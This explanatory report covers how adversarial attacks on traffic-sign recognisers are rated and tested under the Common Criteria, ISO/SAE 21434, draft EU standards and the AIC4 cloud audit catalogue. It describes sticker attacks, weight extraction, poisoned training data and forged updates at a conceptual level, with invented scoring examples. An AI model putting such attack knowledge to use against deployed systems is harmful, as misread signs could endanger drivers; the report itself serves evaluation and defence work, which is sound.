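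The researchers measured the attacker's effort in three ways. The attack took 1,037 seconds, including the training of the network. It used 9% of the processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory on a desktop computer. It took 21 steps: 10 to acquire the necessary knowledge, 6 to reach the goal and 5 to target a label. The researchers found no common unit for time, memory and steps, so they reported the three results separately, along with a fourth value for the damage.

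The damage value of 4.62 doesn't match its description. The calculation subtracts each of four scores (accuracy, precision, recall, and F1, which combines precision and recall) from 1 and adds the results, so the total can't exceed 4. The published scores give 3.89.

The study covers one attack on one network and has no data on other attacks for comparison. A single score is still possible, since the Common Criteria produce one using agreed point values, but the study shows that deciding how many points a month or an expert is worth takes judgement. Seventeen minutes on a desktop computer would earn 0 points for time and equipment, but the measurements leave out the attacker's main obstacle, which is getting access to half of the supplier's training data.

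Yamaguchi and Aoki calculate a probability instead. They draw a tree of the ways to attack a system, with separate branches for the neural network and for conventional steps such as placing the sticker. For each attack method, they multiply the measured error rate by a value between 0 and 1 for how readily attackers can use it. They then multiply the highest product by the probability of each conventional step. In an invented example, a method fools the network 80% of the time and scores 0.5 for ease of use. The attacker has a 30% chance of getting the model details and a 90% chance of placing the sticker unhindered. The resulting probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 11%.

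This solves the problem of stickers that work only sometimes, because the calculation includes the success rate. The other inputs are weaker. Yamaguchi and Aoki suggest estimating the probability of conventional steps from past data such as crime reports, which are unlikely to contain much about adversarial stickers. Further up the tree, they take a weighted sum of the branches, so adding a difficult digital route can lower the total even though the sticker attack is as easy as before. A security rating shouldn't work like that, since an attacker can choose the easy route.

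*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) also multiplies scores. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about a particular attacker, and each answer becomes a score between 0 and 1 for one condition of an attack. Multiplying the scores means that one impossible condition rules out the attack, whereas in a sum easy conditions could offset it. The method scores digital and physical versions of an attack separately, and combines these scores with success rates from the research literature and with the possible damage.

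The method has two drawbacks for certification. It rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on the list gets 1 and the hardest gets 0, however easy or hard they are in absolute terms. This works for deciding which risk to tackle first, but it provides no threshold that a product could pass. The published success rates may also greatly overstate how often attacks succeed against a complete product, as Wang and colleagues found on commercial cars.

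O'Donoghue, writing about certification, says that evaluators apply the smartcard method to products it was not designed for because there are few accepted alternatives. The method concentrates on physical attacks on single devices and barely considers attacks that combine several flaws. In his example, an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm chip needed four vulnerabilities, each of which would earn only 6 to 8 points for identification by itself. Similarly, if a sticker has to beat both the network and the sign memory of a recogniser, a rating for the network alone would be too low.

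### Attack feasibility in the vehicle standard

Carmakers already use a version of the attack rating. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, bases risk on an attack's impact and feasibility. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting explain in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that United Nations vehicle regulations lead customers to request evidence of compliance throughout the supply chain. A recogniser's supplier may therefore have to rate the sticker attack long before a Common Criteria laboratory examines the product.

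The standard recommends three ways to rate feasibility. The first is attack potential, which uses the same five factors as the Common Criteria. The second uses the exploitability values of CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The third is based only on how close the attacker has to get. Röttgermann and colleagues expect the three to give different results for the same attack. A sticker on a sign is hard to rate with the third method, because the attacker has to go to the sign but not near the car.

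| Attack potential score | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | high |
| 14–19 | medium |
| 20–24 | low |
| 25 or more | very low |

The points for four factors match those of the generic table. For elapsed time, Röttgermann and colleagues list longer periods, with 0 points for up to a week, 1 for up to a month and 4 for up to six months. Evaluator A's total would then be 15 and B's would be 4, so A would rate the sticker's feasibility as medium and B as high. The generic table's time points would give the same ratings.

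However, B's rating means the product fails under the Common Criteria, whereas under ISO/SAE 21434 it goes into a risk assessment together with the possible harm, and the company then decides what to do about the risk. A high feasibility rating is a reason to add a safeguard, perhaps outside the network, but no certificate depends on it.

Some companies use HEAVENS, an older scheme that leaves out elapsed time. To compare it with attack potential, Röttgermann and colleagues set the time points at half the sum of the other four factors. The two schemes agreed in 189 of 256 combinations and never differed by more than one level. However, the comparison calculated time from the other factors instead of estimating it independently, so the agreement doesn't show that time is unimportant. The formula would give too few points to a sticker that needs weeks of road tests but no special skill.

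### What AI agents do to time and expertise

The points for time and expertise assume that people do the work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Mythos had found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. According to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, BSI president Claudia Plattner took the announcement very seriously and expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities". The BSI is also Germany's Common Criteria certification body.

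These were flaws in conventional software, so the case is relevant to the steps around the sticker, such as reading a network's weights out of a camera or turning experimental code into a working attack. It doesn't show how well an agent designs stickers. Suppose an agent lets a layman do in a week what evaluator A expected an expert to do in a month. A's total drops from 18 to 9, and the recogniser fails at every level. If the agent can also extract the weights, the total loses the 7 points for knowledge and falls to 2.

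Restricted access to the agent may also raise the attack's score. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos to the public and gave access to companies such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft so they could fix their software. Because its distribution is controlled, such an agent would count as bespoke equipment and add 7 points. The layman's attack would then score 16, and the recogniser would pass at level 3. Once a comparable agent is freely available, the score would fall back to 9.

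Agents can't speed up every part of the attack. Someone still has to print the sticker, put it up and drive past it in different light. If the attack needs 42 days of road tests, it keeps its 7 points for time.

Scheme bodies have begun to discuss this. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an attack, but doesn't propose points for it. According to ICCC (2026), the head of Italy's certification body was to lead a panel at the Rome conference that included the project editor of ISO/IEC 25959. ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* lists among the panel's subjects how AI is changing the calculation of attack potential, and whether evaluators can rely on AI-assisted analysis or might lose skills by using it. Until the schemes agree on a rule, evaluators could at least record which AI tools they assumed the attacker had, so that later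 readers can tell when a rating is out of date.

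## How a laboratory would evaluate a perception component

Suppose a supplier applies for a Common Criteria certificate for its traffic-sign recogniser at AVA_VAN level 3, the highest level it can practically reach for now. CCMB prescribes each step of the evaluator's work, from checking the product's version number to the final verdict. Most of the steps suit a neural network well enough. Problems arise because the procedure assumes that the product has a clear boundary and that a test of a suspected weakness gives the same result every time. The supplier and its test results below are invented, but the procedure is CCMB's.

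### Drawing the boundary

The supplier first has to decide what the TOE is.

| TOE | What the evaluator attacks | What the certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Image files | Whether an attack survives the camera and the sign memory |
| The camera chain: camera, network and sign memory | Real signs, the device's sockets, its software updates | What the car does with a wrong reading |
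| A vehicle function, such as automatic speed control | All of the above, in a moving car | How other car models behave |

Testing the network alone is the cheapest option, since the evaluator needs only a computer and a set of images. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues did this in a trial audit described in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023). They assumed that a separate detector had already found the traffic signs and cut them out of the camera picture. Such a test cannot reveal whether a sticker would stop the detector from finding a sign.

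The carmaker cares most about the vehicle function, but the supplier doesn't build the brakes or the speed control. The camera chain is probably the best compromise to evaluate, because it is what the supplier sells and it includes the sign memory that probably defeated many of the hiding attacks on commercial cars.

In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues warn that testing AI components individually may give a poor picture of the whole system's weaknesses. They describe two ways to deal with this. A laboratory can test each model alone and then test progressively larger assemblies, or it can test the complete system first and examine the components only if the system fails. The second approach saves work, but a system may pass only because the laboratory didn't find the right attack.

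ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the committee that maintains the ISO version of the Common Criteria, is studying the boundary problem more generally. It says the existing concept of a TOE assumes an IT product on the customer's premises, which may not fit AI or cloud services. One option is to redefine the term in the next revision of the standards. The committee extended the study by six months in September 2025 (*WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Kunming September 2025*, 2025) and by another six months in March 2026.

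### Writing the security claim

The supplier now has to state in the security target what the recogniser does for security. For a smart card this is routine, because the Common Criteria include a catalogue of requirements for functions such as encryption and access control. The catalogue has no requirement for reading an altered sign correctly, but the supplier may define its own, provided an evaluator can check objectively whether the product meets it.

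A requirement of 95 correct readings in 100 daylight approaches, with up to a tenth of the sign covered, would meet that condition. But another supplier might choose 90 readings, or a twentieth of the sign, and buyers would struggle to compare the two certificates.

The planned standard ISO/IEC 26160 could provide common wording. ISO describes it as a set of AI-specific notes on applying the existing assurance requirements and evaluation steps, and it may also add a new class of functional requirements for AI. The project is at an early stage, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 asked the editors for a first working draft by 12 June 2026 and experts for comments by 31 July.

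### Searching for attacks

Before looking for attacks, the evaluator checks that the recogniser under test is the version named in the security target. If it isn't in a known state, the evaluator installs it using only the supplier's instructions. The test site must also meet the assumptions in the security target that are relevant to the test.

The supplier must list third-party components. For a recogniser, these might include a pre-trained network from the internet. This is useful to know because an attacker can download the same network and use it to design stickers.

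The evaluator then searches specialist publications, research papers and conference proceedings for known attacks. How far this search goes depends on the type of product, the evaluator's experience with it, the assumed attacker and the available design documents.

Next, the evaluator reads the supplier's documents and speculates about what could be wrong. CCMB calls this a flaw hypothesis methodology. It provides five general headings, to which the certification body can add weaknesses typical of the product. For the recogniser, the evaluator might come up with these suspicions:

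- Bypassing: a sticker stops the detector from finding a sign, so the network never gets to name it.
- Tampering: someone replaces the network's weights through the device's diagnostic socket.
- Direct attacks: someone tries one sticker after another until the network misreads the sign.
- Monitoring: someone copies the network by observing the data that flows between chips. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite a study that stole AI models in this way from a type of connection used in automated vehicles.
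- Misuse: the manual lets a carmaker switch off the sign memory without warning of the consequences.

The evaluator must record the reason for dropping a suspected vulnerability. CCMB's example of such a reason is restricted physical access, which may protect a device in a locked room but not a sign on a public road.

### Focused and methodical searches

At level 3, the search through the supplier's documents is "focused". The evaluator follows up areas of concern, such as an interface so complex that its designers may have made mistakes, and otherwise reads a representative sample. The approach can change during the search; for example, an evaluator who notices that the training set has few photographs taken at dusk could concentrate on dusk and only spot-check the code of the sign memory. The choice of documents may also depend on what an attacker could obtain.

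At levels 4 and 5, the search is "methodical". The evaluator decides in advance what to examine and how, and should agree the approach with the certification body. The evaluator may no longer sample the documents and has to show that the search covered all the information in them. Level 5 uses practically the same steps as level 4, but assumes a stronger attacker.

It is unclear what a complete search of a neural network would involve. The evaluator has to examine the whole implementation, which for ordinary software means the source code. For a network it presumably means the weights, but nobody can find a flaw by reading those. Even ResNet-18, the fairly small network in the trial audit by Alagarswamy and colleagues, has about 11 million weights.

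The evaluator could instead examine the training data and the training program, which determined the weights, or run a systematic series of attacks covering every type of sign at several distances and in different light. The notes in ISO/IEC 26160 would be a natural place to define what counts as a complete search, since without a rule two laboratories could both report one after doing entirely different work.

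### Running the tests

For each remaining suspected weakness, the evaluator writes a test procedure. It describes the equipment, the starting conditions, how to trigger and observe the product's behaviour, the expected result and how to end the test. Another evaluator should be able to repeat the test and get an equivalent result. For a test with a sticker, the procedure would have to include the print file, the type of paper, the car's speed, the lighting and a rule for what counts as a correct reading.

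The evaluator can add unplanned tests if something unexpected turns up. If a suspected weakness turns out not to exist, the evaluator should find out whether the mistake was in the reasoning or in the supplier's documents.

CCMB accepts that details such as time stamps may differ from what the evaluator expected, but the overall result "should be identical". This works for a password check. However, a sticker may hide a sign on three of ten approaches on Monday and none on Tuesday, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Only the success rate is repeatable, and measuring it takes many approaches to the sign.

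Suppose the recogniser reads the sign correctly on 20 out of 20 approaches. If the approaches are independent, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The evaluator needs 59 approaches without an error to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At two minutes each, 299 approaches take about ten hours and cover only one sticker on one sign in one kind of weather.

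CCMB lets the evaluator replace some physical tests with calculation, for instance to show how many attempts an attack would probably need to succeed. If a sticker on a road sign fools only some cars, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more after placing it, because each car that drives past is another attempt.

### How many misread signs make a vulnerability?

At level 3, the product fails if an attacker with less than Moderate attack potential can exploit a weakness. CCMB's rule doesn't define "exploit" for a function that sometimes fails without any attacker. Rain, dirt and low sun also cause misreadings, so every recogniser would fail if a single misread sign counted as an exploit.

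The security target has to set a limit on misreadings, and the evaluator has to compare altered signs with clean ones. If the recogniser misreads 2 of 100 clean signs and 4 of 100 signs with stickers, the difference may well be due to chance. The limit should also depend on the kind of error, since a car that reads a speed limit of 30 as 80 could kill someone, while one that reads 50 as 30 is a nuisance to the drivers behind it.

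Suppose the supplier has set a limit of 5 errors per 100 approaches for each kind of error, and the evaluator tests three suspicions. The points are listed in the order time, expertise, knowledge of the TOE, window of opportunity and equipment.

| Suspicion | Test result | Points | Consequence at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker hides a stop sign | 1 error in 100 approaches | not needed | No vulnerability found |
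| A sticker turns a limit of 30 into 80 | 40 errors in 100 approaches | 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 6 | Fail |
| An attacker installs new weights through the diagnostic socket | Works every time | 4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18 | Residual vulnerability |

The recogniser fails the evaluation because of one sticker. The supplier might respond by comparing each reading with a digital map and rejecting a limit of 80 in a residential street, and the evaluator would then test the new version. The attack through the socket always works, but it requires an attacker with Moderate attack potential, so it would prevent certification only at level 4 or 5.

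If the limit were 50 errors in 100, the same recogniser would pass. The evaluator can measure the error rate but has no basis for deciding how many errors are acceptable. That depends on what the car does with the reading, which the carmaker knows better than the supplier or the laboratory.

### An audit design for automated vehicles

CCMB's procedure gives an evaluator little help with choosing attacks on a neural network or noticing when an attack was done badly. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, several of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose an audit for AI components in automated vehicles that addresses both problems. They draw on an online workshop with 21 academics and do not report a trial of the audit.

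Under the proposed scheme, the auditor would have white-box access to the model in order to test the worst case. A real attacker probably won't have this access, because carmakers keep their models secret. The auditor must therefore be independent and someone the carmaker trusts with its model. White-box access doesn't guarantee a strong test, however, since an attack that doesn't suit the model can fail and give a false sense of security.

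The auditor should try both to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "yield", and to produce any answer other than "stop". There is no scientific consensus on how much alteration to allow in tests of automated cars, so the auditor has to choose a limit and document the choice. Because searching for every possible weakness would take too long, the auditor also has to weigh computing time against the chance of finding one.

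Two sanity checks can reveal a faulty attack. The attack's success rate should rise as the permitted alteration to the input grows, and a very large alteration should reduce the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. If either check fails, the auditor should look for a fault in the attack before concluding that the model is robust. The report should include the results of these checks, the reasons for choosing each attack, its settings, and the model's accuracy with and without it.

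The audit should take place before the model goes into use, and again after every significant update or advance in attack techniques. This would be expensive for a recogniser that receives a new network every few months. An EUCC certificate, by comparison, can remain valid for five years unless something prompts a reassessment.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues also warn that developers often optimise models to pass the audit, which doesn't make them robust in general. Public software makes this easy, since the largest collection of attacks they found contained 41 methods for fooling a trained model, and a developer could train a network against all of them. Ordinary vehicle tests have a similar problem, because a developer could tune a car to react to the standard dummy pedestrian but not to people in different clothes. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the tests secret and using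 attacks the developer did not train against.

The laboratory can keep its test procedure secret and still meet CCMB's requirement for repeatable tests by giving the full procedure to the certification body but not the supplier. But a supplier whose product fails will want to see the sticker that fooled it. Once the supplier has trained the network on that sticker, a retest with it proves very little, so the evaluator needs to design new ones.

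### A trial audit of a sign recogniser

Alagarswamy and colleagues at the car supplier ZF, the BSI and the German evaluation laboratory TÜViT drew up 50 requirements for AI in vehicles, based on existing safety and security standards. They audited a sign recogniser against three of these requirements. They chose a sign display for the driver from ten possible driving functions, mainly because it was simple to test, and rated its relevance to safety as low.

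The recogniser was a ResNet-18 trained on the GTSRB traffic-sign photographs. Evaluating each requirement meant choosing the parameters, describing the procedure and giving a verdict.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Simulated heavy rain; more than 90% correct required | about 79% correct | Fail |
| 7, with a different worst case | Digital attack on the images; same threshold | about 21% correct | Fail |
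| 30: training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of documents, code and data | Three separate sets | Pass |
| 33: explanations of the model's decisions | Heat maps showing which parts of 60 images per sign type mattered most | Mainly the centre of the image | Pass |

The trial shows that auditors can turn a general requirement into a test with a clear verdict, but the verdict depends heavily on their choices. The recogniser would have passed the rain test if the threshold had been 75% instead of 90%. Alagarswamy and colleagues say the 90% threshold is only an example and that experts would have to justify the figure for a real product.

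An average over all signs can also hide dangerous errors. The rain test used 2,580 images, and GTSRB has 43 types of sign. If each type had 60 images, a network could misread every image of four types, including stop signs, and still pass with 90.7% accuracy.

The attack may have been too weak, in which case the network is even easier to fool than the 21% figure suggests. The attack had a "perturbation budget" of 0.3, but the study doesn't specify how it measured this. If every pixel could change by 30% of its full range, the alteration was large enough that an undefended network's accuracy should have dropped to about the level of random guessing, which is roughly 2% for 43 types of sign. The sanity checks that Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend would have helped to show whether the attack was too weak.

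The pass for requirement 33 is weak evidence too. The network receives pictures already cropped around the sign, so it isn't surprising that the centre matters most. The heat maps suggest that the network relies on the sign rather than the background, but they don't show that it will classify the sign correctly with a strip of paper on it. The network passed requirements 30 and 33 but misclassified four out of five attacked images, so a buyer shouldn't take good records and plausible explanations as signs of resistance to attack.

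Alagarswamy and colleagues point out that physical attacks are a greater threat than the digital attack they used, and more important to test. They planned to add real hardware and more complex systems, and to work towards a formal technical guideline.

### Attacking the model or the assets around it

The trial audit attacked the model itself by feeding it altered images. Some evaluators would rather test whether an attacker can gain access to the model and its data. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a modular protection profile for all types of machine-learning system, and argues that traditional penetration testing of AI-specific assets is a solid basis for certifying an AI system. Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs was to present it in Rome on 1 October, according to ICCC.

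The recogniser's obvious assets are its weights, training data and software updates. The evaluator would try to steal the weights, insert manipulated pictures into the training set or install a forged update.

There are good arguments for this approach. Laboratories already have the skills and equipment, and they don't have to decide how many misread signs are too many, because a forged update either installs or it doesn't. The supplier can also correct the flaws that the evaluator finds, whereas almost any network will misread some altered picture. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that conventional vulnerabilities seem to be more common in practice than attacks on the models, and that many AI engineers regard adversarial examples as a performance problem. They know of no confirmed attack using adversarial examples on a car in ordinary traffic.

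Seira Hidano, co-editor of ISO/IEC 25959, the planned attack rating for deep learning, makes the opposing case. In the abstract of the Rome talk, Hidano argues that AI faces threats of its own, such as adversarial examples and poisoned training data. ICCC therefore describes traditional security measures as "often insufficient". The sticker's maker, for example, never touches the device, so the recogniser could read a limit of 30 as 80 even if its weights and updates were perfectly protected.

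This objection seems decisive for a sign recogniser, because an evaluation that leaves out altered signs misses the easiest attack. Penetration testing of the assets is still necessary, partly because it shows how easily an attacker could get the model's weights, which affects the rating of the sticker attack.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI is looking for a method that works for many products, and in 2025 it set up a working group with French evaluation laboratories. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the outcome as generic approaches, based on the Common Criteria with some extensions, that are not tied to particular uses or evaluation levels. ANSSI wants international approval for them. A generic method would save the schemes from starting over with every product, but someone would still have to add the details for traffic signs, such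 as the size of the stickers and the acceptable error rate.

### The draft European standard and Article 42

The protection profile takes its list of assets from CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282 on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, which went out for comment in May 2026. Oddly, the draft gives more support to the opposing view, because it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and has a section on adversarial testing, with rules on choosing attacks and on what the attacker knows. A laboratory that used only the list of assets would miss that section.

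The draft defines an adversarial example narrowly, as a "small perturbation" of a normal input, which may not cover two strips of paper across a speed limit sign. A separate definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that can alter the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The draft also lets providers substitute another measure for a technique that isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify the substitution in their technical documentation.

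The choice of what to attack has legal consequences under the EU AI Act. Under Article 42, as adopted in 2024, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference is in the Official Journal. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers. The Act's cybersecurity requirements, in Article 15, include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. If a certificate covered only the protection of weights and updates, the provider of a system for which adversarial examples matter would have to show by other means that it had dealt with them.

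A provider can also gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft could become one once it is finished and cited in the Official Journal.

Carmakers would benefit less directly. The EU regulates vehicles separately, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that further acts under the vehicle legislation set the detailed requirements for driver assistance and automated driving. A certificate for the sign recogniser would carry a similar presumption only if the vehicle rules provided for it.

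## What an AIC4 audit establishes about robustness

Most standards for testing AI products are still drafts, but auditing firms can already examine cloud-based machine-learning services using the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), which the BSI published in February 2021. An AIC4 report can give customers a good account of how a provider deals with attacks on its models, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the models withstand those attacks.

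### Which services the catalogue covers

The BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is for AI services that use standard machine-learning methods and improve their performance with training data. The BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* lists deep neural networks among these methods, and image classification and language processing as typical tasks. Auditors would have to adapt the criteria for other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Using the AIC4 is voluntary.

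The catalogue covers only cloud services, so a vehicle's onboard perception is outside its scope. An auditor could, however, examine a cloud service that identifies the signs in a map publisher's road photographs. If a car supplier used an audited cloud service to train its network, the audit would not cover the finished network in the car.

*Explainable AI*, from the chatbot software maker Cognigy, suggests that companies running AI on their own computers can also use the AIC4 criteria. A car supplier could also borrow from them, but it would still need tests with a camera, real road signs and bad weather.

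### How AIC4 builds on C5

AIC4 extends the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5), the BSI's minimum requirements for cloud services of any kind. The BSI introduced C5 in 2016, according to AWS. C5's requirements cover general matters such as staff and the organisation of information security.

AIC4 adds only AI-specific criteria to those in C5. For example, C5 criterion OIS-06 requires a provider to have systematic risk management, and AIC4 criterion SR-02 requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks as part of it. The BSI therefore says that customers usually need both reports. Salesforce's *C5 (ISAE 3000) Report* on its AI products Einstein and Agentforce concerns the general cloud criteria, so customers would need other evidence about attacks on the models.

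It is less clear whether a provider must have a C5 report before an AIC4 audit. KPMG, which offers such audits, says it must. The BSI also calls C5 a prerequisite, but adds that AIC4 could in principle be combined with a comparable catalogue.

heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that a 2026 edition of C5 has replaced the 2020 one. AIC4 predates the new edition, so auditors may have to check whether its references to C5, such as OIS-06, still lead to the right requirement.

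### The security and robustness criteria

One of AIC4's seven groups of criteria, labelled SR, covers security and robustness. Its criteria address the provider's work from identifying threats to explaining the risks that remain.

SR-02 requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in its risk assessment. For a service that reads traffic signs, these would include altered image files, stickers on real signs and poisoned training data. The BSI also mentions attacks that extract data from a model. An auditor can inspect the list of risks, the reasons for each rating and the dates of the provider's reviews.

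The provider must also develop suitable tests for detecting malicious attacks and run them regularly, according to Cognigy, which has been through an AIC4 audit. The auditor can ask for the test plan, the settings of each attack, the results for each version of the model and the record of who approved its release. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) call access to such material "outside-the-box". This access can reveal that a team skipped a test, which nobody could find out by sending pictures to the model.

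The BSI also requires providers to systematically analyse the possible consequences of a lack of robustness and to put countermeasures in place. A sign-reading service might retrain its network on altered pictures or limit how many pictures a customer can submit per hour. A separate criterion, DM-02, requires it to control who can access the training data. The auditor can check the change records, the access rights and whether the team repeated the test after changing the model.

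Some risk will remain, and the provider has to tell customers about it in the audit report. The report should explain what form of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it and what its limits are. An auditor can compare this explanation with the internal test results. For example, if the provider has tested only altered image files, it has no basis for claiming that the service resists stickers placed on physical objects.

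The customer bears the remaining risk. Unlike the Common Criteria, AIC4 does not specify how capable an attacker the service must resist, so this risk may include an attack that a layman could carry out in an afternoon.

The BSI itself says it is an open question how far auditors can assess robustness, because researchers have yet to answer many basic questions about it.

### What the two types of report cover

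AIC4 auditors follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than financial accounts. According to Cognigy, this means only an auditing firm can do these audits. The BSI uses the same standard for C5 and says AIC4 audits can take similar forms.

A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the provider's controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. *Audit Opinion* (2026), by the German auditing firm HKKG, is a Type 1 C5 report on the Polish cloud provider CloudFerro as of 27 February 2026. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. SEEBURGER's *Attestation by an independent auditor* (2025) is a Type 2 report on the software company's cloud services from 11 June to 10 December 2025.

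A Type 1 report can show that the provider had a suitable procedure for attacking its own models, perhaps before anyone had used it, while a Type 2 report can show that the provider followed the procedure for several months. Customers should therefore prefer a Type 2 report and check the dates it covers. HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025) on another CloudFerro service covers the year to 7 June 2024. A report like that would give a customer in 2025 no evidence about models released after that date.

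If the auditor finds a problem, the report lists it as an "exception". Cognigy says providers usually have a preliminary assessment with the auditing firm so they can deal with problems beforehand.

Customers normally get the report from the provider. The BSI recommends asking for a new one regularly, for example every year, and reading it critically, because the agency neither chooses the auditors nor reviews their reports. Access may come with conditions, such as the confidentiality statement that readers must click through in Salesforce's *C5 (ISAE 3000) Report* on its Data Cloud service. An outside researcher trying to repeat a provider's robustness test might never see the details.

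### Two sign-reading services

Suppose the map publisher is choosing between two cloud services, both with a Type 2 report under AIC4. The choice matters to drivers because a misread speed limit would end up on the map, which a car might use to check its own camera. The following example uses invented figures to show how each provider might meet the requirement to test its model.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
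|---|---|---|
| Attack the provider chose | Tiny changes to the pixels of an image file | Printed patches on up to a tenth of the sign, designed to beat the model's defence |
| Lowest acceptable accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Latest result | 88% | 55% |
| What the provider did | Released the model, as its procedure allows | Released the model without the fix and retest its procedure requires |
| Auditor's finding | No exception | Exception |

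The auditor is right in both cases, because provider A followed its procedure and provider B broke its own rule. But the publisher can't conclude that A's model is harder to fool, because A never tested it against B's patches, where it might score 20%.

Provider B could have avoided the exception by setting its threshold at 50%, or by keeping its original threshold, improving the model and recording a successful retest. Only the second option would have made the service more robust.

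The auditor has some influence on the choice of test, because an ISAE 3000 opinion also covers whether the controls are suitable. But that judgment depends heavily on a risk assessment that the provider writes itself. If A's assessment lists stickers as a serious threat, a test with tiny pixel changes doesn't address that threat, and the auditor should object. If A has rated stickers as unlikely and given a plausible reason, the same test may look suitable.

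Finding a missing retest also takes some luck, because auditors usually examine a sample of records. If B released 25 versions during the year and the auditor checked five at random, the chance of picking the one without a retest would be 20%.

If the providers disclose the attack, the threshold and the result, the map publisher can learn more from the reports by reading these as well as the auditor's opinion. It can also put stickers on a few signs, photograph them and send the same pictures to both services. This small black-box test would compare the services directly, which the two reports do not do.

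### The case for and against auditing the process

The strongest argument for AIC4 is that it covers the whole life of a service, from development and testing to operation. A cloud provider may replace its model every few weeks, and a laboratory could hardly repeat a full evaluation each time. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that even if the model stays the same, earlier results can become less representative when the incoming data or conditions of use change. An auditor can at least check whether the provider repeats its own tests.

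Auditing firms can also do this work now. In C5 audits, they already check whether companies follow their procedures, and they don't have to wait for researchers to agree on the best attack or for a laboratory to develop new equipment. Some of the problems they look for are serious. For example, if anyone in the company can change the training pictures, a good test score from last month means little.

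The main argument against AIC4 is that it sets no common level of resistance. Owotogbe and colleagues say evidence from one type of change doesn't establish robustness against others. Under AIC4, two providers can make entirely different claims and both get a report without exceptions. Penetration testing under the Common Criteria is stricter in this respect, because the evaluator chooses the attacks and rates them against a fixed scale.

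An AIC4 audit could establish more about robustness if the catalogue required a minimum set of attacks and publication of the results. The auditor would also need some attacks that the provider had not seen, and many of the skills of a testing laboratory to use them.

Owotogbe and colleagues compiled a more general list of what a robustness audit should include. They took 43 requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners strongly supported 41 and suggested another, on external components and supply chains, which would matter for a sign-reading service built on a freely available network. The ratings show only that practitioners find the requirements relevant and practical. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them produce better findings.

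### Documented uses

The best-documented AIC4 audits concern chatbots. Cognigy's *AIC4 Tested* (2021) announced that the auditing firm PwC had examined the company's software for automated customer service. Riepl's *Trustworthy AI for your customer dialogs* reports that Deutsche Telekom's Conversational AI Suite, which uses this software, also passed a PwC audit. Neither announcement mentions which attacks the companies tried on the chatbots or how often the attacks succeeded.

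Marketing can easily overstate an AIC4 audit result. The BSI says that no certification procedure exists for AIC4 and warns that having a report doesn't in itself mean a service is robust enough for a given use. Yet Cognigy's announcement described its software as "officially certified" and claimed that only AI with an AIC4 check is safe and trustworthy, and KPMG offers help with obtaining "AIC4 certification".

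A Deutsche Telekom flyer with a file name dated 18 December 2025 still advertises that the Cognigy platform meets the AIC4 criteria. The original audit was in 2021, so customers relying on this claim should ask which period the latest report covers.

Cognigy mentions image recognition as another possible use, including services that run an already trained model. So a sign-reading service would be a reasonable candidate, although the chatbot audits offer little guidance on testing one.

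### Present status and later catalogues

The BSI has decided not to update AIC4 because international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly. The page that reports this decision also includes a statement that a revision will cover reinforcement learning, so parts of the page may be out of date. The BSI still wants AIC4 to contribute to international standards and European certification schemes.

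Other organisations continue to use the catalogue as a reference. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, compares it with a list of 247 AI security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. AIC4 fully matches 210 of them, partly matches 34 and lacks 3. This is the closest match of the five frameworks compared; the EU AI Act fully matches 50. The comparison covers only what the documents require, so it doesn't show that a service with an AIC4 report is hard to fool.

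KPMG presents AIC4 as a practical way to implement the AI Act's security requirements. An AIC4 report may help a provider organise its evidence, but it isn't a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, so it doesn't create the presumption of conformity under Article 42.

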